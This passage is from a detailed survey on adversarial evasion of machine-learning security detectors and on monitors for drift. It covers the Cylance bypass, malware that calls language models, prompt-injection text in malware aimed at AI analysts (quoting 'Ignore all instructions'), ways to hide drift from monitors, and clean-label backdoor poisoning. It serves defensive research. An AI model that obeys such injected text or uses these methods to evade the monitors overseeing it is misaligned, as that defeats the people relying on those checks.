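Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, and experts had to check them by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Among the others, they examined a small subset and found tricks that are decades old. Two of the researchers described 11 evasion tactics in a 2023 talk, according to Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*

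Simple changes to a phishing page can evade detection because many phishing detectors compare a page's appearance with the websites of well-known brands. A fake login page that closely resembles the real one is therefore easier to detect, so an attacker might distort the logo or leave it out and hope that the victim doesn't notice.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people notice phishing pages that evade a detector. A security company supplied hundreds of pages from late 2022 that its detector had failed to block, most of them poorly made. The researchers showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some of the better pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others as fake.

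The detector in that study blocked a page if its confidence that the page imitated a brand was high, and accepted the page if its confidence was low. Pages in between went to analysts, although users could still open them. Such a queue leaves out the most successful evasions, because an attacker who used gradients well would push the detector's confidence low enough that no analyst would see the page.

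The 9,000 samples that Apruzzese and colleagues studied were also uncertain cases, so they are weak evidence about gradient attacks. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Even if these were a random sample of the uncertain pages, and gradient attacks always left recognisable traces, finding no traces would still be compatible with gradient attacks making up to 3% of the uncertain pages. At 3%, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

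### Why attackers may not need gradients

Attackers with expertise can need much less computation. In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Lowd and Meek's algorithm typically needed at least 9,000 queries per spam message, though it attacked a different kind of filter. The third-placed team submitted a solution first and the winners last, so the attack with fewer queries may have taken more working time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

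Real systems also give attackers less feedback than laboratory models do. Facebook's spam detector has four layers that combine learned models with other methods. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and deep learning is mostly useful in the last. Because the verdict depends on several layers and is not immediate, a spammer whose message is blocked may not know which change would have gotten it through.

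*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about network intrusion detectors. Outsiders cannot read these models' gradients or easily query them, and the paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of concrete evidence that any intruder has used gradients for evasion. It uses this point to argue against resource-intensive defences and for its own lightweight one.

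Attackers may not need gradients to evade a detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which parts of an input to change, but suggests that a real attacker could try random changes and keep those that work best.

### Emails that passed every filter

Messages that victims report are more direct evidence of successful evasion. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied five companies that together receive over 60 million emails a month. Commercial security products stopped 17% of those emails. Over ten months, the researchers collected 1,551 malicious messages that had passed every filter and that employees had then reported, about three for every million emails delivered.

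Most of the attacks were small campaigns, which give automated systems little data to learn from. The attackers had often registered their websites weeks in advance, because many products treat a new website as suspicious. Registering early is mimicry of a single feature, the site's age, and fits the definition of adversarial drift well if attackers adopted it in response to those products.

Other tactics kept the harmful content away from the detector. Some messages contained a QR code, so the victim opened the page on a personal phone outside the company's defences. Some phishing sites tried to recognise automated visitors and showed them a harmless page. A better classifier would not help much against these sites, because the page it receives is harmless.

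### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber published a mimicry attack on CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product with a learned model. The earlier PDF study had targeted PDFrate, a research service.

Skylight's researchers found that Cylance's model relied heavily on text strings and strongly favoured those from a particular video game. They added strings from the game to malicious files, which changed the score without changing what the programs did. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they reported that this worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

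BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, confirmed the problem but denied Skylight's claim that the bypass was "universal". It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Both accounts could be true, because a file that fools the model may still trigger another component when it runs. Skylight's percentages do not measure how many of the altered files would have done damage on a fully protected computer.

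BlackBerry fixed its cloud-based scoring within three days. According to CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, the company added checks for tampering, trained the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected these changes to stop the published strings from working and make similar attacks harder for attackers to find, but did not expect an easy solution to the general weakness. BlackBerry also asked SE Labs, an independent testing organisation, to examine the new version (BlackBerry, *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated*, 2019).

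In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb (2019) criticised Skylight for publishing without telling the vendor first. Researchers carried out the attack as a demonstration, so it proves that a deployed product was vulnerable, but not that criminals were exploiting the weakness.

### What have language models changed?

Language models can help attackers write malware and produce variants of it. A few malicious programs also use a model while they run. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five families with new uses of AI:

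| Family | Use of AI | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Asks a model to rewrite the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Asks a model for scripts that search and encrypt files | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Asks a model for commands that collect documents | Used in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools on the victim's computer to search for passwords and similar secrets | Used in operations |
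| FRUITSHELL | Contains text meant to mislead AI-based analysis | Used in operations |

Only PROMPTFLUX was designed to rewrite itself. It asks Google's Gemini model for code that evades antivirus software, and one version requests a complete rewrite every hour. Each rewrite would change the file's hash and so evade hash matching, as older forms of polymorphism do. But in the samples Google first examined, the author had switched off the self-update function. Google concluded that the malware was still in development or testing and could not yet compromise a victim's network or device. Google also disabled the accounts and other resources behind the activity, which it could do only because the malware depends on an outside service.

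The report's summary says attackers are using malware that changes its behaviour in active operations. PROMPTSTEAL fits that description because the Russian state-backed group APT28 used it against Ukraine, but it generates commands and does not rewrite itself. In a later update, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said the main benefit to attackers was higher productivity, for example in researching targets and developing malware.

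Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 AI-linked malicious files for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) and found 12 of them on customers' computers. It counted a file as AI-linked if AI was part of the program, its delivery or just its branding, so the collection included cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. Many of the other 393 files were research code that nobody had aimed at a victim, or files that companies had used to test their own defences. The 3% found on customers' computers is therefore not the success rate of attackers who use AI.

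There were also many more than 12 attacks, since one file, a fake recipe app, appeared at more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 searched for particular files by their hashes, so it would not have counted new variants of them. The data from customers' computers end in June 2025, more than a year before the report came out, so we can learn little from them about attacks with newer models.

Eight of the 12 files were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that a language model probably helped write. (The report's text mentions seven versions, but its file list has eight.) Unit 42 treats seven builds in six days as a sign of AI assistance, although a programmer could easily rebuild a program that often without it.

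Unit 42 reports that Palo Alto's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer, and that none required a new detection method. Arctic Wolf, another security company, found that 39% of the AI-assisted malware it analysed had no detections from signature-based antivirus products at the time of collection. These findings are compatible because Palo Alto's products also observe what a program does. Arctic Wolf's figure shows that signatures missed many new files, but showing that AI made the difference would require the same figure for malware written without AI.

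Language models may matter more for automating trial and error. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents helped develop malware and test it against security products. Its central tool generated custom Windows programs and had nearly 80 modules for testing. An attacker with such a system can try many variants before sending one to a victim.

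### Text addressed to AI analysts

Some defenders extract the text from a suspicious file and give it to a language model, which returns a verdict or answers an analyst's questions. The model may mistake a sentence in the file for an instruction. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, Cisco Talos, 2026) traces attempts to exploit this in 84 malware samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. FRUITSHELL was the first of these families. Nine other scripts, by at least four actors, copied its message to the model word for word.

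The best techniques steered the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of Talos's test runs. Their success rate against companies' own systems is unknown. Fetterman argues that the text is always detectable because it has to be readable. A signature could catch the nine copies, but an attacker could reword the message, as spammers do.

### How much evasion goes unrecorded?

A successful evasion is recorded only if someone discovers it later. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found cases of evasion and poisoning that the media had never covered, though such incidents seemed less common than other security incidents.

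Undiscovered attacks distort estimates of which methods attackers use, as well as estimates of how many attacks occur. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 crude evasions and 100 sophisticated ones, and defenders discover 500 of the crude ones but only two of the sophisticated ones. Sophisticated attacks then make up 0.4% of the known cases, although their true share is 9%. This bias could affect the field evidence that attackers prefer simple methods, but not the economic argument for simple methods, which does not depend on which attacks defenders discover.

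Finished code also may not show whether a language model helped write it. For *Fake AI, real malware*, Sophos reviewed 86 customer cases that its staff had tagged for AI involvement in the year to June 2026, and confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34 of them. The 86 would not include cases where the attacker's use of AI left no trace.

Security companies have products to sell, which can bias their reports in either direction. Unit 42's conclusion that existing defences are sufficient suits Palo Alto, which sells such defences and whose products the report recommends. A company with a new defence against AI-written malware would benefit from a more alarming conclusion. Outsiders can look up the 12 files Unit 42 lists but cannot check its customers' data.

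The field studies therefore give a minimum count of evasions, but not the share of attacks that succeed. The 1,551 phishing emails are only the ones that employees noticed and reported. To estimate how many they missed, analysts would need to check a random sample of delivered mail. If the reported messages were the only malicious ones, a sample of a million emails would contain about three of them.

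## Can a defender notice adversarial drift before labels arrive?

The most direct sign that a detector has become outdated is a rising error rate. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Botacin and Gomes used in their simulations, tracks the error rate *p* and its standard deviation, *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*i*) after *i* inputs. It keeps the values from the moment when *p* + *s* was lowest, and signals drift once

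*p* + *s* ≥ *p*ₘᵢₙ + 3*s*ₘᵢₙ

If a spam filter did best after 10,000 messages, with an error rate of 2%, then *s*ₘᵢₙ is 0.14 percentage points and the signal comes when *p* + *s* reaches 2.42%.

A defender can't count a detector's errors without correct labels, which are expensive and can arrive weeks late. In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) estimated that labelling just 0.5% of all tweets to check a hate speech detector would cost $50,000 a day and require about 350 people. Most of that money would be wasted on checking a detector that still worked. Several monitors therefore look for drift in unlabelled data, so that the defender pays for labels only after an alarm.

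### Comparing old and new data

A simple monitor compares recent inputs with older ones, for instance to see whether some words have become more common. It reacts to every change, including ones that don't affect the detector. If a football tournament filled the mail with the word "goal", the monitor would raise an alarm even though the six-word filter's scores would not change. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that the same shift can ruin one classifier and leave another that uses different features unharmed. False alarms waste experts' time, and an attacker could trigger them deliberately to exhaust the labelling budget.

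Such monitors can also miss real changes. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, usually examines one feature at a time. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) notes that testing features separately misses changes in how they occur together. Suppose half of all messages contain "prize" and the other half contain "invoice". If half later contain both words and half contain neither, each word still appears in 50% of messages, so the test detects no change.

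Hinder and colleagues mainly studied monitors that compare two time windows. These miss changes that cancel out within a window. Let the inputs at time *t* be a mixture of two kinds, with a share *f*(*t*) of one kind. A monitor that compares each window of length *l* with the window just before it cannot detect the changes if, at all times,

*f*(*t*) = *f*(*t* + *l*)

For example, suppose a monitor compares the last seven days with the seven days before, and spammers send disguised spam only on Sundays. Every seven-day window includes one Sunday, so both windows have the same mix of messages. The monitor could still detect the first Sunday of the campaign, because the week before had no such spam. If it instead compares each week with a fixed reference period, the spam escapes detection only if the average mix also matches that period. Such patterns can therefore hide fluctuations, but not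 a lasting change in the average.

Experiments on artificial data supported the theory well. Hinder and colleagues built streams of 1,000 points and recorded the smallest p-value that a test found in each stream, where a value near 0 means detection. With a fixed reference window of 100 points, the smallest p-value for one periodic stream lay between 0.28 and 0.63 in the middle 80% of 500 runs, so the monitor missed the drift. With a reference window of 150 points, it fell to 0.00. An attacker therefore has to know the window lengths to hide drift, and a defender can make hiding harder by running several monitors with different windows.

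### Keeping the scores steady

A monitor can compare the classifier's scores instead of the inputs, and so ignore changes that do not affect the classifier. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, tested whether an attacker could evade a classifier without disturbing the distribution of its scores. They trained a neural network on BODMAS, a collection of Windows files with 2,381 features, and gave the attacker full knowledge of it. The attacker minimised

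*L*(*x*′) + α*R*(*x*′, *x*) subject to |*x*′ⱼ − *x*ⱼ| ≤ δ for every feature *j*

The loss *L* is small when the network classifies the altered file *x*′ as harmless. *R* penalises differences from the original *x*, and α sets the weight of this penalty. One choice for *R* is the ℓ2 distance, the straight-line distance between the feature lists. The features were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so δ = 0.0005 allows a change of 0.05% of a standard deviation.

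Acharya and Zhang measured the shift in scores in several ways, including the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*), with *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

*P* and *Q* are the distributions of scores before and after the attack, and the divergence is 0 if they are identical. At δ = 0.0005, the ℓ2 penalty reduced it from 0.0212 to 0.0124. (The reported values appear to be square roots of the divergence, because they agree with the other distances in the same table only if they are.) But the attack also went unflagged without the penalty, and the network accepted only about 3.1% of the malware in either case. Most of that 3.1% may be ordinary misses, because the figure includes any malicious files the network would have accepted without the attack.

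Larger changes made the attack effective but visible. The table gives the population stability index (PSI), another measure of the shift in scores. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is negligible and one above 0.25 is large. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty compares the relative sizes of a file's features before and after the attack. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty compares the altered files as a group with the originals.

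| Penalty | Largest change per feature (δ) | Malware accepted | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 3.1% | 0.10 |
| None | 0.1 | 72.0% | 0.51 |
| KL | 0.1 | 52.7% | 0.38 |
| ℓ2 | 0.1 | 3.1% | 0.08 |
| ℓ2 | 0.2 | 3.5% | 0.09 |
| MMD | 0.1 | 58.5% | 0.30 |
| MMD | 0.2 | 94.9% | 0.33 |

The ℓ2 penalty kept the scores steady mainly by preventing the attack from working. The MMD penalty gave the attacker a better tradeoff at large budgets. At δ = 0.1, it got more malware accepted and caused less drift than the plain attack, but the drift was still large, with a PSI of 0.33.

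The experiment compared the same malware before and after the attack, but a monitor without labels has to watch all files together, which makes drift harder to detect. If malware makes up 5% of the files and the harmless ones stay the same, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions is only a twentieth of the gap for malware alone.

### Counting inputs near the boundary

Margin density drift detection (MD3), which Sethi and Kantardzic developed in the 2017 paper, watches the share of inputs that the classifier is unsure about. For a support vector machine, these are the inputs in a band around the decision boundary called the margin. For other models, the defender trains many versions on random subsets of the features and counts the inputs on which they disagree. The monitor updates the share *M* after each input:

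*M*ₜ = λ*M*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)*m*ₜ

Here *m*ₜ is 1 if the input falls in the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how slowly old inputs lose their influence. The method raises an alarm when *M*ₜ differs from its normal level by more than θ standard deviations, with θ usually set to 3.

Suppose the six-word filter's margin covers scores from −0.5 to 0.5 and normally contains 2% of the mail, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The alarm threshold is then 3.5%. If 5% of the mail is "Urgent prize transfer" and the spammers add "regards", "meeting" and "invoice", the scores of those messages drop from 3.4 to −0.1. This raises the share of mail in the margin to about 7% and sets off the alarm. On ten datasets, four of them from computer security, MD3 did about as well as a monitor that had every label, and it caused far fewer false alarms than monitors that compared features.

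A monitor that tracks the margin misses spam that the detector confidently scores as legitimate. If the spammers also drop "urgent", the score falls to −1.1, the same as for "See you at lunch", and the share of messages in the margin stays at 2%. A monitor that compared all scores might detect that messages scoring 3.4 had disappeared, but the reason would be as unclear as it is when a signature matches fewer messages.

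An attacker who cannot see the scores can estimate them, like the careful attacker in the mimicry experiments. In simulations from 2018, Sethi and Kantardzic had such an attacker discard every planned attack with a confidence below 80%. MD3 missed the attack on all four datasets. They designed the attacker to avoid uncertain regions, so the result shows that an attacker can evade MD3, but not that ordinary spammers do.

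### A second model on hidden features

Sethi and Kantardzic proposed Predict-Detect to catch such attackers. The defender ranks the features by how informative they are and assigns them alternately to two models. The prediction model gives the verdicts, so attackers can probe it. The defender keeps the detection model's outputs hidden and uses them only for comparison. The monitor tracks how often the two models disagree, using the same kind of running average and alarm as MD3.

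The six-word filter could be split so that the prediction model uses "prize", "regards" and "urgent", and the detection model uses "transfer", "meeting" and "invoice". If both keep the old weights and the constant of −1.1, "Urgent prize transfer" scores 1.9 on the prediction model and 0.4 on the detection model, so both flag it. A spammer who probes the prediction model learns to write "Prize transfer. Regards", which scores −0.6 there. It still scores 0.4 on the detection model, so a wave of such messages raises the disagreement between the two models.

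After an alarm, the defender labels a batch of inputs and retrains both models if accuracy has really fallen. The features can stay with the same models or the defender can divide them again. A new division tends to give better models, but it may gradually reveal the hidden features to a patient attacker. Sethi and Kantardzic tested both options on streams of 20,000 inputs in which the attack began halfway through. The table gives the accuracy over the whole stream:

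| Data | No updates | MD3 | Predict-Detect, same division | Predict-Detect, new division | Monitor with every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 74.2% | 74.2% | 85.4% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 73.9% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten 0 and 8 | 71.9% | 71.7% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, the method needs labels for less than 6% of the data on average. In longer streams with five attacks each, the version with new divisions used 5% on every dataset. The version that kept the same division averaged 6% and used 7% on the handwritten digits. These percentages depend heavily on the simulation, because each alarm used 1,000 labels in a stream of 100,000 inputs. Five attacks therefore required labels for 5% of the data even without false alarms, and rarer attacks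 would have required fewer.

Half of the inputs in these streams were harmful, which made the attacks easy to notice. If the models disagree on 40% of attacks and agree on everything else, they disagree on 20% of inputs when half are attacks, but on only 0.4% when one in a hundred is. Checking the inputs they disagree on is still a good way to find attacks. On artificial data with 10% harmful inputs, 43% of the labelled batch was harmful when up to half of it was drawn from the disagreements, compared with 10% when the batch was chosen at random.

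An attacker who copies a harmless file's features wholesale, as Šrndić and Laskov did with PDFs, could still fool both models.

### Distance from the known classes

A classifier's confidence can mislead even without mimicry. If it knows only two malware families, its probabilities for them must add up to 1, so it may assign a file from a third family to one of them with high confidence. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, instead measured how far a file is from everything in the training data. They used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input *x* into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it as *x̂*. Training minimises the average of

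‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ[(1 − *y*)*d*² + *y* max(0, *m* − *d*)²]

The left-hand term makes the compressed version keep enough information to rebuild the input. The bracket applies to pairs of inputs, where *d* is the distance between their compressed versions and *y* is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 otherwise. It pulls members of the same class together and pushes members of different classes away from each other until they are at least *m* apart.

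CADE then compares a new file's distance *d* from the centre of each class with the usual distances in that class:

*A* = |*d* − *d̃*|/MAD, with MAD = *b* × median |*d*ⱼ − *d̃*|

Here *d̃* is the median distance of the class's training files from the centre, *d*ⱼ is the distance of training file *j*, and *b* is a constant. Dividing by MAD adjusts for how spread out each class is. Suppose five training files lie at distances of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. The median is 1.0, the median deviation from it is 0.1, and with the usual *b* = 1.4826 the MAD is about 0.148. A new file at distance 1.4 scores 2.7 and one at 1.8 scores 5.4. CADE flags a file if its lowest score over all classes is above 3.5, so it would flag the file at 1.8 unless that file scored 3.5 or lower for another class.

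In a test on a security company's Windows malware, CADE trained on 10 families and then had to recognise files from 160 new families as drifting. It achieved an F1 score of 0.95, which combines the share of drifting files found with the share of alarms that were right. Yang, Guo and colleagues designed it mainly to detect new families rather than changes within known ones. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) argues that a separate autoencoder like CADE's can neglect the patterns the classifier relies on, and so miss drift that matters to that classifier.

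### How unusual is an input for its class?

Transcend, which Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, introduced, expresses the fit between a file and a class as a p-value:

*p* = (training files in the class that are at least as unusual as the new file)/(all training files in the class)

Suppose a classifier calls two new files harmless. Of 200 harmless training files, 120 are at least as unusual as the first file and 6 are at least as unusual as the second, so the new files' p-values for the harmless class are 0.60 and 0.03. Because the classifier chose that class, these p-values are the files' credibility. A file's confidence is 1 minus its highest p-value for any other class. If the two files have p-values of 0.02 and 0.01 for malware, their confidence is 0.98 and 0.99. Multiplying credibility by confidence gives 0.59 for the first file and 0.03 for the second, and the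 second file's low product suggests drift.

*Transcending Transcend* (2020) describes an improved version, Transcendent, which sets a separate threshold for each class. It quarantines files that fall below their class's threshold until an expert analyses them.

The theory behind p-values assumes that old and new files are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Under that assumption, a harmless file has a p-value of 0.05 or less about 5% of the time. Drift breaks the assumption. *Transcending Transcend* gives this as a likely reason why CP-Reject, an earlier rejection method, worked much better on PDF malware, which drifted little, than on Android and Windows malware. Transcendent beat CP-Reject on the PDFs too.

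How a defender measures "unusual" matters a great deal when an attacker is involved. One common measure is distance from the decision boundary, under which a file deep on the harmless side counts as a typical harmless file. A malicious file that mimics harmless ones well enough for the detector to confidently misclassify it also falls deep on that side, so this measure doesn't flag it as unusual.

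### Fooling the classifier and the monitor together

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested a defence in which analysts examine the most drifted files and block any malware among them. An attack succeeded only if the classifier classified the malware as harmless and the file was not among those examined. In most tests, the analysts examined 500 files from one month, about 8% of the 6,212 Windows files or 12% of the 4,103 Android apps.

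The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and used it to train a surrogate of either the classifier or CADE's autoencoder. The attacker then used the surrogate to calculate a single change to apply to all malware. For the Windows files, this change could only increase feature values, and could affect only 17 of the 2,381 features. As in the study by Acharya and Zhang, the attack altered lists of features without building working programs.

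Most attacks evaded the classifier when it was used alone. On Windows files, attacks using the surrogate classifier succeeded 77.7% of the time when they could change each feature by up to a quarter of its range, and 100% of the time when they could change it by up to its full range. On Android apps, their success rate rose from 72.1% with 50 changed features to 98.9% with 500.

CADE detected many of the large changes because they produced unusually high feature values. The autoencoder placed these files far from the centre of the harmless class, so they ranked among the most drifted. Enlarging an already large change could therefore lower the attack's overall success rate, even though it fooled the classifier more often. Attacks built with a surrogate autoencoder worked better against CADE than those built with a surrogate classifier, because they were designed to move files directly towards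 the harmless centre.

Transcendent was weaker against large changes generated with the surrogate classifier, even when it used the same kind of autoencoder. It measured distance from a decision boundary, so a file could be far from the centre of the harmless class and still count as safely harmless. On Windows files, it did much worse with the classifier's last layer than with the autoencoder, because the classifier's training had not forced the two classes far apart. CADE's separate autoencoder, a weakness according to the 2024 criticism, was an advantage here because a file that evaded the classifier did not automatically evade the monitor.

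A stronger attack was possible, because the attacker aimed each change at one surrogate and never optimised against both together. An attacker could also send thousands of strange but harmless files to fill the analysts' fixed 500 places, which would let less unusual malware through.

### Poisoning the monitor

Defenders often add the most drifted files to the training data, which lets an attacker influence both models. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested this with a clean-label backdoor, a pattern planted in correctly labelled harmless files for later use in malware. With the surrogate classifier and the largest allowed change, 100 poisoned Windows files were enough for 100% success against the classifier alone. The experiment favoured the attacker, because every file the defender added was poisoned.

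Adding more poisoned files sometimes lowered the attack's overall success rate against CADE and against Transcendent with an autoencoder. Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to the autoencoder having to reconstruct each file. To do that, it has to keep the poisoned files distinguishable, and there is little room near the harmless centre, so it learns to place files with the pattern farther away.

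The measurements support this explanation only in part. One autoencoder compressed Windows files to eight numbers. When the pattern came from a surrogate of the same design, the average distance of the attacker's files from the centre of the harmless files grew from 1.15 with 100 poisoned files to 2.33 with 1,000. When the pattern came from the surrogate classifier, the distance fell slightly, from 1.77 to 1.67. In a larger, 128-number autoencoder, the distance did not grow overall with any of the patterns on Windows files, though it did on Android apps.

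## Which defences hold up when attackers adapt?

A drift alarm doesn't block attacks by itself. The defender still has to change the detector, and attackers can respond to the change. To compare defences, we need to know how much extra work each one creates for the attacker, what burden it places on the defender, and whether anyone has tested it against an attacker who knew about it. Such a test can reverse the conclusion about a defence, as it did for the drift monitor MD3.

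### Retraining with expert labels

The usual response to drift is active learning, in which experts regularly label a selection of new inputs and the defender retrains the model on them. Chen, Ding and Wagner applied this to Android malware in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023). The defender can train a new model from scratch each time or continue training the old one on the new labels. Li and colleagues report that neither method works well when labels are very scarce.

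A few labels can still help. In one test in *Trident*, a classifier made of decision trees got labels each month for a random 1% of the previous month's Windows files, or roughly 70 files. Its average detection rate rose from 93.6% to 95.8%, and its false positive rate fell from 0.10% to 0.08%. Earlier research on the same files had found that randomly choosing which files to label worked about as well as more complex methods.

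Retraining limits how long an evasion stays useful, but it doesn't stop attacks that arrive before labels are available. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* found that retraining did not clearly make models harder to attack. An attacker may also poison the new training data.

Some defenders try to save work by retraining only after a drift alarm. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared this with retraining on every batch and with never retraining. They sorted each of five large Android malware families by time and split it into batches of 50 files. Their new drift detector draws a boundary around most of one batch, then calculates the ratio of files outside it to files inside for the next batch. If 5 of 50 files are outside, the ratio is 5/45 = 0.11. If 20 are outside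 in the next batch, the ratio jumps to 20/30 = 0.67, and a large enough jump triggers retraining.

Retraining after alarms was only slightly less accurate than retraining on every batch, and required far fewer new models. But the classifiers distinguished malware families from one another, so the experiment did not measure how well they separate malware from harmless files. The drift detector also watched batches from a single known family, which a defender could assemble only after labelling the files. Because they had so few samples, the researchers tuned the classifiers on the test data, and they describe the resulting accuracy as an upper bound. Unlike Acharya and Zhang's work, none of the 400 experiments included an attacker who tried to avoid an alarm.

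### Training on attacks

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered inputs before attackers send them. The defender looks for model settings θ that solve

min over θ of Σ max ℓ(*y*, *f*_θ(*x*′)), with the maximum over all *x*′ in *A*(*x*)

*A*(*x*) is the set of altered versions of *x* that the defender expects an attacker could make. The inner maximum finds the version that the current model handles worst, and the outer minimum adjusts the model to handle those versions better.

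Suppose a spammer can add any of the three ordinary words to "urgent prize transfer". The worst version for the six-word filter contains all three and scores −0.1. The training step then changes the weights so that the filter flags this version. If that step gave "invoice" a positive weight, the spammer would leave the word out. The defender therefore has to search for the worst version again after every change to the model.

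The search for evasions is harder for decision trees, which have no useful gradient. Kantchelian's thesis, *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, presents algorithms that automatically find evasions of tree ensembles. Adversarial boosting then adds trees to correct the errors and repeats the attack. On the thesis's benchmark task, the resulting ensemble was five times less susceptible to evasion than an ordinary one.

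All of this protects only against the changes in *A*(*x*). For this reason, PDFrate's defence against altered files failed when the attacker used a different kind of alteration.

### Can a detector adapt to drift and resist attacks?

Li and colleagues tested adversarial training on AdvDA, a malware detector designed to adapt to drift with few labels. AdvDA turns each Windows file into an image, and a neural network extracts features from it. Training minimises

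*L*(old files) + λ₁*L*(new files) + λ₂Ω

*L* is the classification loss. Ω is large when a second network can easily tell the features of old files from those of new ones, so minimising it makes the two look alike. The detector can then apply what it learned from many old labels to new malware. ("Adversarial" in AdvDA's full name refers to the contest between these networks, not to an attacker.)

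The researchers updated the detector monthly with 500 labelled files from that month and tested it on the next month's malware, five times in all. One attacker had full access to the model and used gradients to change every pixel by up to 2/255 or 8/255 of its range. This attack altered the image but did not produce a working program. The other attacker could only query the detector for scores, and used the tool MalGuise to rearrange real programs while preserving their functions.

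For the defence, Li and colleagues trained the detector on inputs altered by one attack or the other. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%:

| Training | Full access, small changes | Full access, larger changes | Query access | Malware detected without an attack | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
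| Small pixel changes to old and new files | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise versions of new malware | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise versions of old and new malware | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Each defence worked against the attack it was trained on, but gave no reliable protection against the other. Training on larger pixel changes cut the larger gradient attack's success rate to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware.

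MalGuise's lowest success rate is misleading because the success rates count only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught before the attack. If the rates also hold for everything else each version detects, about 39% of malware would get through with no defence, counting both successful attacks and ordinary misses. Training on altered new malware would reduce this to about 34%. Training on altered old malware as well would raise it to about 70%, mainly because that version misses most malware even when it is unaltered.

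These tests were reasonably demanding. The gradient attacker used the defended model's own gradients and took four times as many steps as the attacks used in training, and MalGuise queried the defended model. But MalGuise's 12.9% success rate against the undefended detector is not a good measure of its strength, because it succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, which reads raw bytes. Its search also stopped after a fixed number of attempts. Li and colleagues consider much longer searches impractical, but an attacker with one valuable program to deliver might be willing to wait.

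One proposed defence combines models trained on different attacks and flags any file that at least one model flags. An attacker would then have to evade every model at once. The defence was proposed without tests, and its false positives could add up. Two models that each flag 1% of harmless files could together flag up to 2%.

### Scores that added content cannot lower

If attackers mostly add harmless content, a defender can rule out that method by design. A classifier is monotone if

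*s*(*x*) ≤ *s*(*x*′) whenever *x*ᵢ ≤ *x*′ᵢ for every feature *i*

In other words, increasing any feature can never lower the score. For the six-word filter, this means having no negative weights. The simplest monotone version ignores the three ordinary words:

score = 2.0 × prize + 1.5 × transfer + 1.0 × urgent − 1.1

| Message | Kind | Original score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent prize transfer. Invoice to follow after our meeting. Regards | Spam | −0.1 | 3.4 |
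| You have won a prize | Spam | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Urgent pr1ze | Spam | −0.1 | −0.1 |
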